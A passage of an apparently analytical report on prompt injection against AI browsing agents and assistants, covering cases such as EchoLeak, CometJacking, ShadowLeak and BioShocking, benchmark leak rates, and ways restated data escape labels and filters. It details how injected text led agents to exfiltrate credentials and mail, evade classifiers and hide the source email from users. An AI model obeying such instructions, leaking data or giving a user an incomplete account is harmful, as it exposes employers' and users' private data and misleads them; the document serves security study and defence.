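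The two sides disagree partly about what a vulnerability is. In *PleaseFix*, Zenity's chief technology officer, Bargury (2026), calls the weaknesses "design choices, not vulnerabilities". He objects that Atlas breaks the same-origin policy, that Claude can run scripts on any website, and that Gemini and Edge can reach services running on the user's own computer. If he is right, a vendor can truthfully reply that the report contains no bug to fix, since the product is meant to read on one site and act on another, but the buyer still faces the risk. CyberScoop's *Researchers discover suite of agentic AI browser vulnerabilities* reported that OpenAI said in December 2025 that such attacks were "unlikely to ever" be fully solved in agentic browsers, though OpenAI expected to reduce the danger.

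Zenity sells protection for AI agents and benefits from alarming results, while the vendors benefit from playing them down. The Comet attack is better supported because Perplexity, which had reason to play it down, reproduced it before fixing it.

### A puzzle that rewards wrong answers

LayerX, another security company, tested the fictional frame in an attack it calls BioShocking, after a video game whose hero obeys a hypnotic phrase. It built a web page with a puzzle and asked six agents to solve it: Atlas, Comet, Fellou, Genspark Browser, Sigma Browser and Anthropic's Chrome extension. The puzzle accepted only wrong answers, such as five for two plus two. Once an agent had worked out this rule, it received instructions from the page to open another address and copy what it found in a text box. That address redirected to a GitHub repository that stood in for the victim's work account and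 contained login credentials in a plain text file.

Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials* reported that all six copied the credentials and gave them to the game, and that none flagged the step as a breach of its rules.

LayerX argues that an agent stops applying real-world safety rules once it learns that wrong answers win the game. This may be right, but the demonstration does not isolate the game's effect, because LayerX reports no comparison in which the same agents received the same copying request without the puzzle. The redirect may have mattered as much as the fiction, since the agent agreed to open a page of the game and was sent to a repository. The agent also had a reason to follow the page's directions that the HR manager's agent would not have, because the user had asked it to play.

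LayerX reports that OpenAI fixed the problem in Atlas, Anthropic's patch failed, Perplexity closed the report without acting, and the makers of Fellou, Genspark and Sigma did not answer. Underhill (2026) covered the attack in *BioShocking AI* on June 29, 2026. Atlas, the only product LayerX lists as successfully fixed, has since been withdrawn.

### Instructions split into pieces

In all these attacks, the page contained a complete instruction. In *Divide and Inject*, Lee, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested whether an agent needs one. They split each malicious instruction into two pieces, for example one naming the data to send and the other naming the recipient. They scattered the pieces through long filler text and ended with a cue telling the agent to find the pieces, combine them and act on the result. They did not allow the cue to mention the action, the data or the target.

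The tests covered seven models working with email, GitHub and Slack. Each model faced 81 combinations of a harmless task and a malicious goal, which might be stealing data, deleting data or damaging someone's reputation. An automated search ran the attack against the agent, then used one model to score how far the attack got and another to rewrite its pieces. It repeated this for up to 129 runs per combination. The success rates are therefore what a patient attacker with a copy of the target can reach, and they overstate the chance that a first attempt works.

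With about 8,000 tokens of filler (a token is a word or part of one), the split attack succeeded in 61.4% of combinations on average. The same search with complete instructions and no filler succeeded in 32.8%. Splitting the instructions without the search succeeded in only 5.1%.

On the four models where splitting had helped most, split instructions never worked without filler and worked in 75.3% of cases with it. Complete instructions worked slightly less often with filler (25.3%) than without it (29.3%). When Lee and colleagues removed both pieces from successful attacks but left the cue, none of the attacks worked any more, so the agents had been assembling the instruction from its pieces.

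Results for individual models differed widely from the averages. Split attacks succeeded 91.4% of the time against Google's Gemma-4-31B and 8.6% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Luna. Splitting made almost no difference on GPT-4.1.

The test closest to an office agent's situation put the pieces in separate tool results, as if one had arrived by email and the other in a shared file. The average success rate was 40.7% with 8,000 tokens of filler and 47.6% with 16,000, though GPT-5.6-Luna never complied. The attackers improved their chances by repeating each piece three times and adding an opening note that encouraged the agent to connect related information. The results still suggest that checking each document separately for a complete malicious instruction is not enough, although a check might catch the cue, since it is a kind of instruction.

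### Injections found on the open web

All the evidence so far comes from demonstrations or controlled tests. Zenity Labs and LayerX used dummy credentials, and neither describes a victim. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026) examines what people put on real websites. It searched 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million hosts, about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages.

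Khodayari and colleagues searched for 3,963 telltale phrases, then checked the matches to exclude tutorials and news articles about prompt injection. In Common Crawl they confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages and 285 hosts. That is roughly eight pages in a million, though they call the practice widespread. Adding results from Censys and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected servers, brought the total to 15,387 injections on 2,042 hosts. The table groups the injections by apparent aim, and some count under more than one.

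| Apparent aim | Injections | Hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt AI systems or corrupt their output | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Stop automated reuse of content or personal data | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Detect AI bots | 3,096 | 245 |
| Override instructions, purpose unclear | 2,632 | 121 |
| Promote a product, source or person | 1,521 | 139 |
| Steal data | 13 | 10 |

Site operators wrote about four-fifths of the Common Crawl injections, largely to annoy, deter or unmask programs that copy their pages, so most are not attacks on office workers. Only 220 came from user contributions such as comments. Of the 13 attempts at theft, nine were aimed at the model's standing instructions and four at other secrets. The injections tend to stay in place. About two-thirds of the affected pages that had an archived copy from a year earlier already contained one at that time.

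Khodayari and colleagues also gave 100 of these texts to 13 models asked to summarise the page. The models followed the injected instructions in 81 of 5,200 runs (about 1.6%). The rate was 8% for small models that read plain text, without the page code showing which elements were hidden. In six runs, the model identified the injection and followed it anyway. These rates are far below the 81% in Wang and colleagues' HR test, but that test used instructions written for the task at hand, while most texts from the open web were crude and aimed at some other system.

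The small number of thefts is only partly reassuring, because a search for known phrases finds injections that tell a model to ignore its instructions but will tend to miss a false company policy or an extra step in accepting a meeting. This search method probably also explains much of the finding that 99% of the injections tried to override the model's task directly. Khodayari and colleagues describe their count as a lower bound and cite a Google analysis in which malicious injections rose 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Common Crawl also holds few pages that require a login, so an injection in the manager's inbox or calendar would almost certainly not appear in it.

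## How internal data are carried to an outside page

For the supplier to get the salary bands, they have to be in the agent's context, and the agent has to pick them out and write them somewhere the supplier can read. The manager's request for the comparison that morning put the bands in the context. The hidden text in the questionnaire has to make the agent do the other two steps.

### Data the agent holds and data it can fetch

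An attacker who takes only what is already in the context depends on what the user did earlier. If the manager had opened the questionnaire in a new chat, before asking about pay, the agent would have had little to disclose apart from its saved memories. But the hidden text can also make the agent fetch the figures from the salary portal with her login, whatever she did earlier.

Perplexity hired Trail of Bits to look for attacks of this kind on its Comet browser before launch. *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet* (Trail of Bits, 2026) describes several that worked in April 2025. In each, the user only had to ask for a summary of a page the attacker controlled, and her Gmail messages ended up on the attacker's server.

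In one attack, the page displayed a fake check for automated visitors. To pass it, the agent had to open a "detection page", which redirected to Gmail, and copy all the text there. In another, the page's text was supposedly stored in three fragments that the agent had to collect and join. The first fragment's address also redirected to Gmail. Neither set of instructions had to mention email, so both looked harmless until the inbox opened.

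One version of the fragments attack added a fake system warning that threatened the agent with shutdown. The testers accidentally misspelled three words in it. When they corrected the spelling, the agent recognised the warning as fraudulent and ignored it. An agent's refusal of one text is therefore weak evidence that it will refuse a slightly different one.

Perplexity's security lead, Kyle Polley, said the audit helped the company find and close these gaps before launch. Zenity Labs' calendar attack on the released browser, described above, used a fake button and different instructions to reach the user's local files.

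An employee can limit the two kinds of theft in different ways. Starting a new chat removes much of the data the agent holds but leaves her logged in. Logging out of the portal stops the agent from fetching more pay data, but the pay bands it has already read stay in the conversation.

### How the agent chooses what to take

An outsider rarely knows exactly what an agent has read. The supplier can name a type of data, such as pay by grade, and hope that the agent has some. The Comet attacks instead specified a location and took whatever was there. An attacker can also ask for the most sensitive item in the model's context, as in EchoLeak. The model then finds the data for the attacker, using an ability to recognize confidential material that would ideally help protect it.

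An attacker doesn't need a channel that can carry a whole document, because the selected data can be very short. A salary band takes a few dozen characters, and the name of the company the manager's employer wants to buy may be a single word.

### The ways out

The most obvious route is a form field, such as the remarks box in the questionnaire. An attacker can also read the data from a public comment, even on a site they do not own. In the Instagram attack described earlier, Trail of Bits could also send the stolen data back through Instagram's own chat when the agent had a tool for operating the page. An employer watching for connections to unfamiliar websites would see nothing unusual.

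Web addresses can carry data too. To open a page, the browser sends the page's address to the server, which can record it. If the agent adds a salary figure to the end of an address on the attacker's site and opens it, the attacker receives the figure, even if no page exists there. An agent with permission only to read the web can therefore still send data out.

The agent can also put the data in a link and wait for the user to click it. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes a flaw of this kind in Microsoft 365 Copilot. A phishing email made Copilot look up sensitive information in the user's inbox and add it, in invisible characters, to a link in its answer. A researcher reported the flaw in February 2024, and Microsoft fixed it that July. Amazon stopped displaying clickable links in its Q for Business assistant to deal with a similar weakness.

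When an answer or a page contains an image, the browser automatically requests the image's address, including any data in it, so the attacker does not need the user to click anything. The image can be a single transparent dot or missing altogether.

Trail of Bits found two less obvious channels in browsers that restricted where the agent could send requests. One used name lookups, in which a computer gets a website's numerical address from a name server before contacting the site. The agent tried to open a non-existent subdomain of an approved site, with the stolen word as part of the name. The site never received a request, but the lookup contained the word, and anyone able to watch unencrypted lookups could read it.

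The other channel was Google Search. The agent searched for the stolen data together with some very rare words. Google's Search Console shows website owners which searches their pages appeared in, so an attacker whose page matched the rare words could read the stolen data there.

These channels all have legitimate uses, and an agent without any of them could hardly browse. Trail of Bits concludes that any tool able to make web requests can leak data, because side channels always exist. Even if a company approved only a well-known encyclopedia and a search engine, its agent could still leak a word through either. Blocking a channel still helps, because the attacker may have to use one that carries less data or is harder for them to observe. For example, a name lookup could carry the competitor's name but would be a clumsy way to steal the whole deal memo.

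### EchoLeak and the channels Microsoft had blocked

The researchers who found EchoLeak had to get past several blocked channels in turn. Their target was Microsoft 365 Copilot, which answers employees' questions using their mail, files, internal sites and Teams chats. Copilot put an outsider's email in the same context as internal data, and the employee read its answers in an ordinary browser, which would load any images they contained. Copilot is not a browser and did not click or fill in anything in this attack, but a browsing agent has the same weakness and more ways to send data out.

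Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, describes the attack on behalf of Aim Labs, which discovered it. Anyone who could email the victim could carry it out.

The email first had to get into Copilot's context. Copilot retrieves material that seems relevant to the employee's question, which the attacker could not predict. So the researchers wrote one long email with sections that looked like guides to common subjects, such as onboarding, HR questions and leave of absence, and repeated the instructions in each. An employee who asked Copilot about parental leave might then get an answer based partly on the attacker's email.

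Microsoft used classifiers to detect injected instructions. The researchers evaded them by wording the instructions as advice to the email's recipient, without mentioning AI or Copilot. The instructions were to take the most sensitive item from the context and put it in a web address on the attacker's server.

The employee's browser still had to request that address. Copilot removed links to outside sites from its answers, but it recognised only the usual notation for a link in Markdown, the formatting language it used. Markdown also lets a writer give the address separately from the link's text, and Copilot did not remove links written that way. The employee would still have had to click one. The researchers then used the same notation for an image, which the browser would try to load without a click.

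Copilot's page had a content security policy, a list of the hosts from which the browser could load images. The attacker's server was not on the list, but SharePoint and Teams, two of Microsoft's own services, were. The researchers found a SharePoint address that would fetch an outside page for the browser, but only if the employee had first accepted an invitation to the attacker's SharePoint site. They then found a Teams address that did the same without an invitation. The employee's browser contacted only Microsoft, and Microsoft's server passed the secret on to the attacker.

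Finally, the email told its "recipient" never to mention it, supposedly for compliance reasons. Copilot's answer then did not cite the email, so the employee had little reason to suspect it.

The attack could take anything in Copilot's context, including the chat history and any files or messages Copilot had retrieved. Ravia calls the fault an "LLM scope violation", in which untrusted text makes the model use trusted data without the user's consent. He compares the model to a program that runs with high privileges on behalf of someone who has few, which is essentially Hardy's confused deputy.

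Aim Labs describes EchoLeak as the first known "zero-click" AI vulnerability. The employee has to ask Copilot something that causes it to retrieve the email, but she doesn't have to open it or click a link. Willison, a programmer who wrote about the discovery, considered it less novel and called it an extended variant of an attack already seen in a dozen products. His term "lethal trifecta" refers to the same combination Trail of Bits warns about: access to private data, exposure to malicious text and a way to send data out.

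Aim Labs reported the flaw in January 2025. Microsoft had fixed it on its own servers by the time it became public on June 11. Fortune (2025) quotes Microsoft as saying that customers did not need to do anything and that the flaw had not affected them. The public vulnerability record for CVE-2025-32711 (GCVE, 2025) also lists no exploitation. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), Microsoft rated the severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5.

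Shortly after the disclosure, Microsoft (2025) listed "deterministic blocking of known data exfiltration methods" among its defences against indirect prompt injection. Like Perplexity's block on local files, this blocking applies regardless of the model's output. But it covers only known methods, and Aim Labs found its Teams address by searching through hosts that Microsoft had approved. In 2026 Willison reported a similar gap, which the researcher Ayush Paul had found in Claude's tool for fetching web pages. The tool's safeguards against data theft had previously impressed Willison.

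An employer's monitoring may also miss requests sent by an agent that runs in the cloud. In an attack called ShadowLeak, an email with hidden instructions made ChatGPT's Deep Research feature search the user's Gmail and open an address containing what it found. The request left from OpenAI's servers, where Deep Research ran. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* points out that neither the user's browser nor the company's monitoring software would necessarily have any record of it. The discoverers reported the flaw in June 2025, and OpenAI fixed it in early August. There was no sign of a campaign against real victims. An agent that runs in the cloud leaves the same gap in monitoring even if its owner has fixed this particular flaw.

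### CometJacking and a check on the data

A vendor can inspect what passes through a channel instead of blocking it. Perplexity's Comet browser had a safeguard against sending sensitive user data out directly, but LayerX evaded it with an attack that became known as CometJacking.

Gispan (2025), in *Is Perplexity Comet Safe?*, explains that a link could open Comet's assistant with a request already in its address. If the user clicked the link, or another page redirected her to it, Comet treated the request as her own. Unlike HashJack, which attached an instruction to a genuine site's address, this attack needed no web page. Another setting in the link made the assistant use its memory of the user instead of searching the web.

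The request told the assistant to gather data from memory and from connected services such as Gmail, then convert the data to Base64, a standard encoding that represents any data as letters, digits and a few symbols, and run a short program to send the result to the attacker. Anyone can quickly decode Base64, but Comet's safeguard did not detect that the encoded data were sensitive and let them through. LayerX built one link that copied the messages in a connected email account and another that took calendar invitations.

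LayerX reported the attack on August 27, 2025. Perplexity replied that it could not identify any security impact and marked the report "Not Applicable". A Perplexity spokesperson gave a different account in *Why AI Browsers Like Perplexity's Comet Could Make the Web Riskier*, Perrigo's (2025) article for TIME, saying that the report was poorly worded and that LayerX had not answered requests for clarification. The spokesperson said that Perplexity later found the problem independently and patched it, and that nobody had ever exploited it. The companies disagree about who caused the delay, but the patch largely settles whether there was a flaw.

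### How often agents copy the data

Researchers demonstrating an attack can keep adjusting it until it works. In June 2026, Wang and colleagues published SOPBench, a benchmark for measuring how often agents carry data from one site to another.

Each attack test has two stages. The user first asks the agent to do an ordinary task involving private data on a source page. She then goes to a sink page on another site and asks for something else, such as a reply to a comment. The sink page contains an injected instruction to write down the private data from the first task. The benchmark therefore measures theft of data the agent already holds, not how often an agent would fetch more. It also assumes that the attacker guesses correctly, because the instruction asks for exactly the data the user has just been working with. In practice, a malicious supplier might ask for pay by grade on a day when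 the manager had looked only at holiday requests.

The ten kinds of source are online shops, banks, airlines, email, calendars, messages, HR portals, document workspaces, health insurers and pharmacies. The five kinds of sink are X, Discord, GitHub, Reddit and Google Forms. The HR portals are recruiting systems with interview notes, job offers and pay details, so they are fairly close to what the manager uses. The document workspaces include financial records, identity records and recruiting notes.

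Wang and colleagues tried two kinds of attack. In the heuristic attack, they wrote the instruction by hand to suit the page, for example as guidance on handling a GitHub issue. In the optimised attack, they used an automated search, much like the one described earlier for split instructions, and ran the agent through both stages with each version of the instruction. The model that scored the results also generated an explanation of why each version had worked or failed, which guided the next rewrite.

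The tests covered five browsers: two older research systems (VisualWebArena and SeeAct), a newer open-source browser (BrowserOS), and two commercial products (Comet and Atlas). The open-source systems completed 100 runs for each pairing of source and sink. The table shows how often BrowserOS leaked HR and document data under the heuristic attack, with two OpenAI models.

| Sink | HR data, GPT-5.4 | HR data, o3 | Document data, GPT-5.4 | Document data, o3 |
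|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 33% | 87% | 67% | 94% |
| Discord | 54% | 67% | 66% | 96% |
| GitHub | 59% | 78% | 83% | 100% |
| Reddit | 3% | 48% | 20% | 84% |
| Google Forms | 81% | 88% | 100% | 100% |

GPT-5.4 leaked less than the older o3 in almost every pairing. The smaller GPT-5.4-mini leaked HR data to X, Discord and GitHub in about 80% of runs.

The kind of outside page matters at least as much. With GPT-5.4, BrowserOS almost never posted HR data on Reddit but entered it in a Google form four times out of five. A likely explanation is that filling in a form already involves supplying information, so one more field fits the task, while personal data is out of place in a Reddit comment. If so, the manager's questionnaire is close to the worst case, and a company that tested its agent only on public comments would underestimate the risk.

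The software around the model also affects the result. With GPT-5.4, SeeAct leaked document data in every run, whatever the sink. Wang and colleagues found that older systems generally leaked more, and suggest that newer browsers may have stronger safeguards, such as BrowserOS's warning about injections. In one exception, VisualWebArena with GPT-5.4 entered HR data in Google forms in 70% of runs, less often than BrowserOS did.

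Optimised attacks were usually more successful than hand-written ones. When BrowserOS used o3, the share of runs in which HR data reached Reddit rose from 48% to 80%. With GPT-5.4, the share rose from 33% to 56% for X but stayed at 54% for Discord. For VisualWebArena with o3, the optimised attack sent HR data to Discord in 83% of runs, compared with 100% for the hand-written text. An attacker who can make many attempts therefore has an advantage, but hand-written instructions already work well enough on many targets.

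The main tests used synthetic pages, which might have made the agents easier to fool, but this probably does not explain the high leak rates. In a smaller test with saved copies of real pages, BrowserOS leaked email, insurance and airline data in 40% to 100% of runs, depending on the pairing and the model, which is similar to the main results. If anything, the reported rates are too low, because Wang and colleagues counted a leak only when the text on the sink matched the targeted data exactly.

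### Three runs each for Comet and Atlas

The figures for the commercial browsers are much less precise. Wang and colleagues had to operate Comet and Atlas by hand, so they did only three runs for each pairing, all with the heuristic attack. The table shows how many of the three runs ended with HR data reaching the sink.

| Browser and model | X | Discord | GitHub | Reddit | Google Forms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
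| Comet, GPT-5.4 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Comet, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Comet, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Atlas, GPT-5.5 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |

Each number in the table comes from only three runs, so any one of them could easily be luck. An agent that leaks half the time would leak in all three runs one time in eight, and in none of them just as often. That is too few runs to show that Atlas is more dangerous on Reddit than on GitHub, or that one model is safer than another in Comet.

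Across all ten kinds of source, the four combinations of browser and model copied the data into Google Forms in 116 of 120 runs. The runs are not a random sample of office use, but chance is unlikely to explain that many leaks. The commercial products had the same weakness as BrowserOS, at least in the versions tested. These results do not show how the successors to Atlas would behave.

### Leaks with no attacker

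Wang and colleagues also ran the two-stage tests without the injected text. The agent visited the same kinds of source and sink pages in turn and did its two ordinary tasks. The researchers saw no leaks, so the attacker's instruction caused the leaks in the tests that included it. Merely having pay data in the context does not seem to make an agent enter them in the next form it fills in.

Tests of the embedded frame described earlier gave the opposite result. In that setup, the user asks the agent to write a summary of the whole page in a text box on the outer page. With no attacker involved, BrowserOS copied data from the frame into the box in every run, for all three models and every pairing of three kinds of source with three kinds of sink.

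The 100% rate applies only to this arrangement. Whether the agent did anything wrong is also debatable, since the user asked for a summary of everything on the page and got one. But she may not have known that part of the page came from another site, or that the text box's owner had no right to see that part. A person doing the job by hand would at least have had a chance to notice that she was copying someone's insurance claim.

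For a company, the risk probably lies more in its own dashboards than in outside pages that frame internal systems. A project page might show staffing costs in a frame from the HR system, next to a comment section that contractors can read. If an employee asks her agent to post a summary of the page there, the agent could reveal those costs to contractors even though no malicious text is involved. A filter that searches pages for injections would find nothing to block, whereas SOPGuard, the defence that Wang and colleagues propose, tracks where the data came from.

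## How data are restated to escape their rules

Anyone who compares the form with the portal will spot salary bands that the agent copied into the supplier's remarks box, but may miss them if the agent restated them first, even though the supplier learns just as much.

Software can enforce a data-handling rule only by checking something it can observe, such as a string of characters, a label on a file or a recipient's address. These stand in for the information the company wants to protect. Restating the data changes what the software checks but keeps the information. An attacker may ask for the change, but agents also routinely make such changes without an attacker, because summarising and rewriting are much of what people use them for.

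### Rules that check the text

The simplest rules search text for words or patterns. Google's data loss prevention (DLP) rules for its Gemini assistant let administrators look for a fixed string, a word from a list, a character pattern or a standard data type such as a US Social Security number. The manager's employer could list the competitor's name and the phrase "Highly Confidential".

Paraphrasing can get data past a rule that blocks listed words. "The foundry across the river" may identify a competitor to any local reader, but it matches nothing on the list. Translation replaces almost every word but usually leaves names and figures alone, so a rule that blocks the name might still work. An agent can also reword figures. If it restates a salary of 120,000 a year as "ten thousand a month", a search for the original digits will not find it.

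Encoding changes the characters, but the recipient can restore the original exactly. In the CometJacking attack, Base64 was enough to get a user's data past Comet's check. A filter can decode common encodings before it searches, but it can't recover the original text from a paraphrase, because many different originals could have produced it.

A summary leaves out most of the text, often including the rule. The line restricting the deal memo to the acquisition team is unrelated to the manager's staffing questions, so even a good summary would probably omit it. The summary would keep the planned purchase because that is the memo's subject. According to *SoK* (2025), a survey of semantic privacy in language models, standard measures such as token overlap, which compares the words two texts share, often miss private content that has been paraphrased or inferred.

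### An average that gives away a salary

A company may forbid its staff to disclose one person's pay but allow them to give out averages, because an average doesn't belong to an identifiable person.

Suppose the payroll department has five members and the supplier's questionnaire asks for their average salary. The agent works it out from the portal and enters 92,000. A follow-up form asks for the average without the head of department, supposedly because she won't be using the software, and the agent enters 85,000. The supplier can now calculate her salary:

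- All five people together earn 5 × 92,000 = 460,000.
- The four others together earn 4 × 85,000 = 340,000.
- The head of department earns 460,000 − 340,000 = 120,000.

The agent never disclosed a salary. A filter that searched both forms for 120,000 would find nothing, because the supplier gets that figure by subtraction. In general, if *n* people earn *A* on average and all but one of them earn *B* on average, the remaining person earns *nA* − (*n* − 1)*B*.

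A minimum group size may not prevent this. If the company allows averages for groups of four or more, both answers are allowed. Rounding helps a little here and much more in a large department. If the agent rounds both averages to the nearest thousand, the totals calculated from them could be wrong by up to 2,500 and 2,000, so the supplier knows only that the head earns between 115,500 and 124,500. In a department of 50, the same rounding would leave a margin of 49,500 either way.

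If the head resigns between two quarterly reports and nobody else's pay changes, a reader can do the same subtraction with the averages in those reports, so nobody has to request an average that leaves someone out.

*SAFENLIDB* (2025), a paper on language models that answer questions about databases, calls this technique aggregation inference. It also describes a version that needs no arithmetic, in which a user asks for the names of all students and then for the names of those without a disability. Anyone missing from the second list has a disability. A language model generated these attack conversations, so they illustrate the method but don't show how often anyone uses it.

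*Multi-Stage Prompt Inference Attacks on Enterprise LLM Systems* (2025) describes attacks in which the attacker uses each answer to choose the next question. Its simulated target is an office assistant with access to internal files. One proposed defence is an attack detector that examines the whole series of requests and answers. That should work better than checking each answer alone, but the detector would have to keep at least a month of records to connect two supplier forms that the agent filled in a month apart. It would also miss two suppliers who compare what they received.

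The deal memo is open to a similar inference without any numbers, since details that are harmless separately could together identify the company's target.

### Labels that stay with the file

According to Microsoft's *Learn about sensitivity labels*, Office files and emails store their sensitivity labels in metadata, which is information kept alongside the text. The label therefore stays with a file when someone moves it, and other companies' software can read the label. If an agent retypes the text elsewhere, it doesn't copy the metadata, so a rule that blocks labelled files has no label to check.

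An agent might also lower a label instead of losing it. By default, a user who lowers the label on a file or email has to give a reason, which administrators can read later. Office apps show this prompt only once per session. An agent using these apps with the manager's login could presumably type a reason, and a malicious page could supply one by claiming that the company announced the acquisition that morning. If the claim were true, lowering the label might be a proper declassification, meaning a deliberate and authorised lowering of the restrictions, but the new label would look the same if the claim were false.

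### When generated text inherits a label

Microsoft has tried to make labels follow the text that its assistant writes. According to Microsoft, when a user creates content with Copilot in Word, PowerPoint or Outlook from a labelled item, the new content automatically inherits the item's label and protection settings. If the sources have different labels, the new content gets the one with the highest priority, which is usually the most restrictive. The user can still replace the inherited label, or remove it if the company doesn't require one.

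In some cases this system is cautious. An inherited label replaces a lower-priority one that somebody chose by hand. Microsoft says that Copilot will not add the text if it can't apply the inherited label, for example because the destination is read-only or the company hasn't made that label available to the user. Administrators therefore have to publish labels to Copilot users as well as document authors, according to Microsoft's setup guidance.

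The table compares this with several other ways for text to leave a labelled source, including Google's equivalents.

| Case | What happens to the label |
|---|---|
| Copilot creates new Word, PowerPoint or Outlook content from a labelled file | The new content inherits it |
| Copilot Chat answers from labelled files | The chat displays the highest-priority label |
| Copilot uses messages from a labelled Teams chat | Copilot does not recognise the label |
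| Copilot uses items from a labelled site or team | The items do not inherit the site's or team's label |
| A user copies a whole file in Google Drive | It depends on how the administrator set up the label |
| A user inserts Gemini's text into Gmail or a Drive document | Google checks the text against the company's DLP policies |
| A person or an agent types text into a web form | The form receives text without the file's metadata |

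The label on a Copilot Chat answer shows the user how sensitive the material is. A page created with the "Edit in Pages" command inherits the label, but a sentence copied into another company's website does not. Microsoft's *Classify and protect Copilot content with sensitivity labels* states that labels "don't apply to prompts or responses directly".

That training page also differs in places from the more detailed documentation. According to the training page, Outlook users choose a label by hand, and Copilot's replies in Teams follow the label of the meeting or chat. The pages may describe different versions of the product. Microsoft advises companies to test how labels behave in the apps they use.

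Google's approach depends more on inspecting content. Google's *REST Resource* describes a copy mode for Drive labels, which determines whether a copy of the whole file always keeps the label, does not keep it by default, or keeps it only if the person copying is allowed to apply that label. The copy mode does not cover sentences taken from the file. Google says it checks generated text that users insert into emails and Drive documents against the company's DLP policies. Those policies would catch a summary of the memo only if it contained something they are set to detect.

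In August 2026, Google (2026) opened a beta test of a feature that uses Gemini to classify Drive files according to an administrator's instructions. A model that classifies text by its meaning could recognise a paraphrase of the deal memo even if nobody knew where it came from. It would have more trouble with the sentence about taking on several hundred people in the spring, which looks like ordinary staff planning to a reader who doesn't know about the deal.

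Both vendors can also stop their assistants from reading some documents. A Microsoft label can encrypt a document so that the user can view it but not copy from it, and Copilot will then generally refuse to summarise it. Administrators of Google's office suite can block Gemini from using files with a given label. However, both controls have exceptions for the browser. Unless the company uses DLP in Edge, Copilot in that browser can use encrypted text from the active tab even if the user has no right to copy it. Google's DLP rules for Gemini's access to Drive do not apply to Gemini in Chrome.

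Copilot Cowork, Microsoft's agent for longer tasks, can also use a browser, and Microsoft lists the start of a browser task among the events it logs. Microsoft's documentation describes label inheritance for the Word, PowerPoint and Outlook content that Cowork creates. The supplier's questionnaire is none of these, so the manager's employer could not rely on inherited labels to protect what Cowork types into it.

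Companies that build their own agents have to decide how the agents should handle labels. In guidance for such projects, Microsoft asks whether a summary of a "Highly Confidential" document should inherit the label, and warns that without an explicit requirement, each development team will decide for itself.

### A new audience or a false purpose

Sometimes the agent can change who can read the data without rewording it. If it copies part of the deal memo into a planning note, the access list on the note's folder applies to the copy instead of the memo's own list.

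Microsoft documents this problem in Channel Agent, an assistant that answers questions in a Teams channel. The agent checks whether the person asking has the right to copy from a document, but it doesn't check everyone else in the channel. Its answer can therefore summarise a document that some readers aren't allowed to open, even though there is no attacker and the person who asked was entitled to the answer. Microsoft warns the person asking about this risk, and administrators can switch the agent off.

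*When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel* (2026), a study of agents that exchange messages, first checks whether a message discloses a protected value, verbatim or restated, and then separately checks whether the recipient was entitled to that value. The same sentence about pay can therefore be acceptable or a leak, depending on which agent receives it.

The purpose of a transfer is harder to check than the recipient, because software usually has only the reason that somebody gives. The manager is allowed to send the salary bands to the finance department for next year's budget. Suppose a colleague there wants them for his own pay negotiation and adds a line to a shared spreadsheet saying that HR supplies current pay for budget planning. That false line might lead the manager's agent to send him the bands "for the budget". The figures would be accurate, the label could stay on the file, and finance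 is an approved recipient, so only the purpose would break the rule.

### A distorted account for the user

The manager can also check her agent's work, but she usually relies on what it tells her. After submitting the questionnaire, the agent might truthfully report that it filled in the headcount, the billing contact and the start date, without mentioning the remarks box. She would then have no reason to open the form and look.

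An attacker can try to cause such an omission, as with the EchoLeak email, which contained an instruction for Copilot never to mention the email. An attacker can also replace the account entirely, as Trail of Bits did with its butterfly summary. The user can then be misled without any data leaving the company, so a control on outgoing data would have nothing to inspect.

### Measurements of reworded leaks

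Researchers have begun to measure how much data leaks through paraphrase. *AgentLeak* (2026), a benchmark for systems of several cooperating agents, searches for unique markers planted in the data and for standard formats such as Social Security numbers, card numbers and diagnosis codes. A language model then judges whether the text discloses a protected value in different words. The markers accounted for 8% of the leaks, the standard formats for 10% and the model judge for 82%.

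The benchmark tries the methods in that order and credits each leak to the first one that finds it, so the 82% may include leaks that aren't paraphrases. An ordinary salary or company name has no standard format, so if an agent copied one exactly, probably only the judge would notice unless it carried a planted marker. The result does show that a filter looking only for markers and standard formats would catch few of the leaks.

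*Observable Channels, Not Just Storage* (2026) more directly compares exact matching with labels assigned by hand or by some similar review of meaning. Of 200 outputs from agent systems, 100 were labelled as disclosing sensitive content, and exact matching found 88 of them. In the other 12, the agent had paraphrased or compressed the sensitive content, but it was still useful to a reader. The missed share, about one leak in eight, is a rough estimate from a small sample, and it would presumably be higher if the agents had been told to avoid the original wording.

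A model judge makes mistakes too. On English text set aside for testing, *AgentLeak*'s judge missed 7.4% of leaks and wrongly flagged fewer than 5% of harmless texts. Those rates may not hold for translated data or for leaks that an attacker has worded to deceive the judge.

*Beyond Refusal* (2026) tested 13 models for leaks of meaning and then had them revise their own text to remove the sensitive content. The average leakage rate fell from 78% to 51%, though the reduction varied by model; GPT-OSS-20B's rate fell from 97% to 38%. The revised answers were somewhat less useful, with the average score falling from 6.04 to 5.45. Existing safety classifiers failed to detect this kind of leak. A company could reduce reworded leaks by having the model revise its own answers, but on these figures about half of the answers would still disclose something.

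Agents clearly can restate data in all these ways, since users ask them to every day, but none of these studies measures how often a malicious page can make a browsing agent reword confidential data. The evidence is thinner than for extraction, where Wang and colleagues ran thousands of tests. It consists mainly of demonstrations, such as CometJacking's encoding and EchoLeak's instruction to hide the source email. Those attacks used reframing to disguise a theft, and their discoverers did not report how often it worked.

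### What exact matching leaves out of SOPBench

SOPBench, the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, cannot settle the question either, because it counts only exact copies of the targeted data. Exact matching is a sensible way to measure copying because it requires no judgement about meaning and is unlikely to count a harmless answer as a leak.

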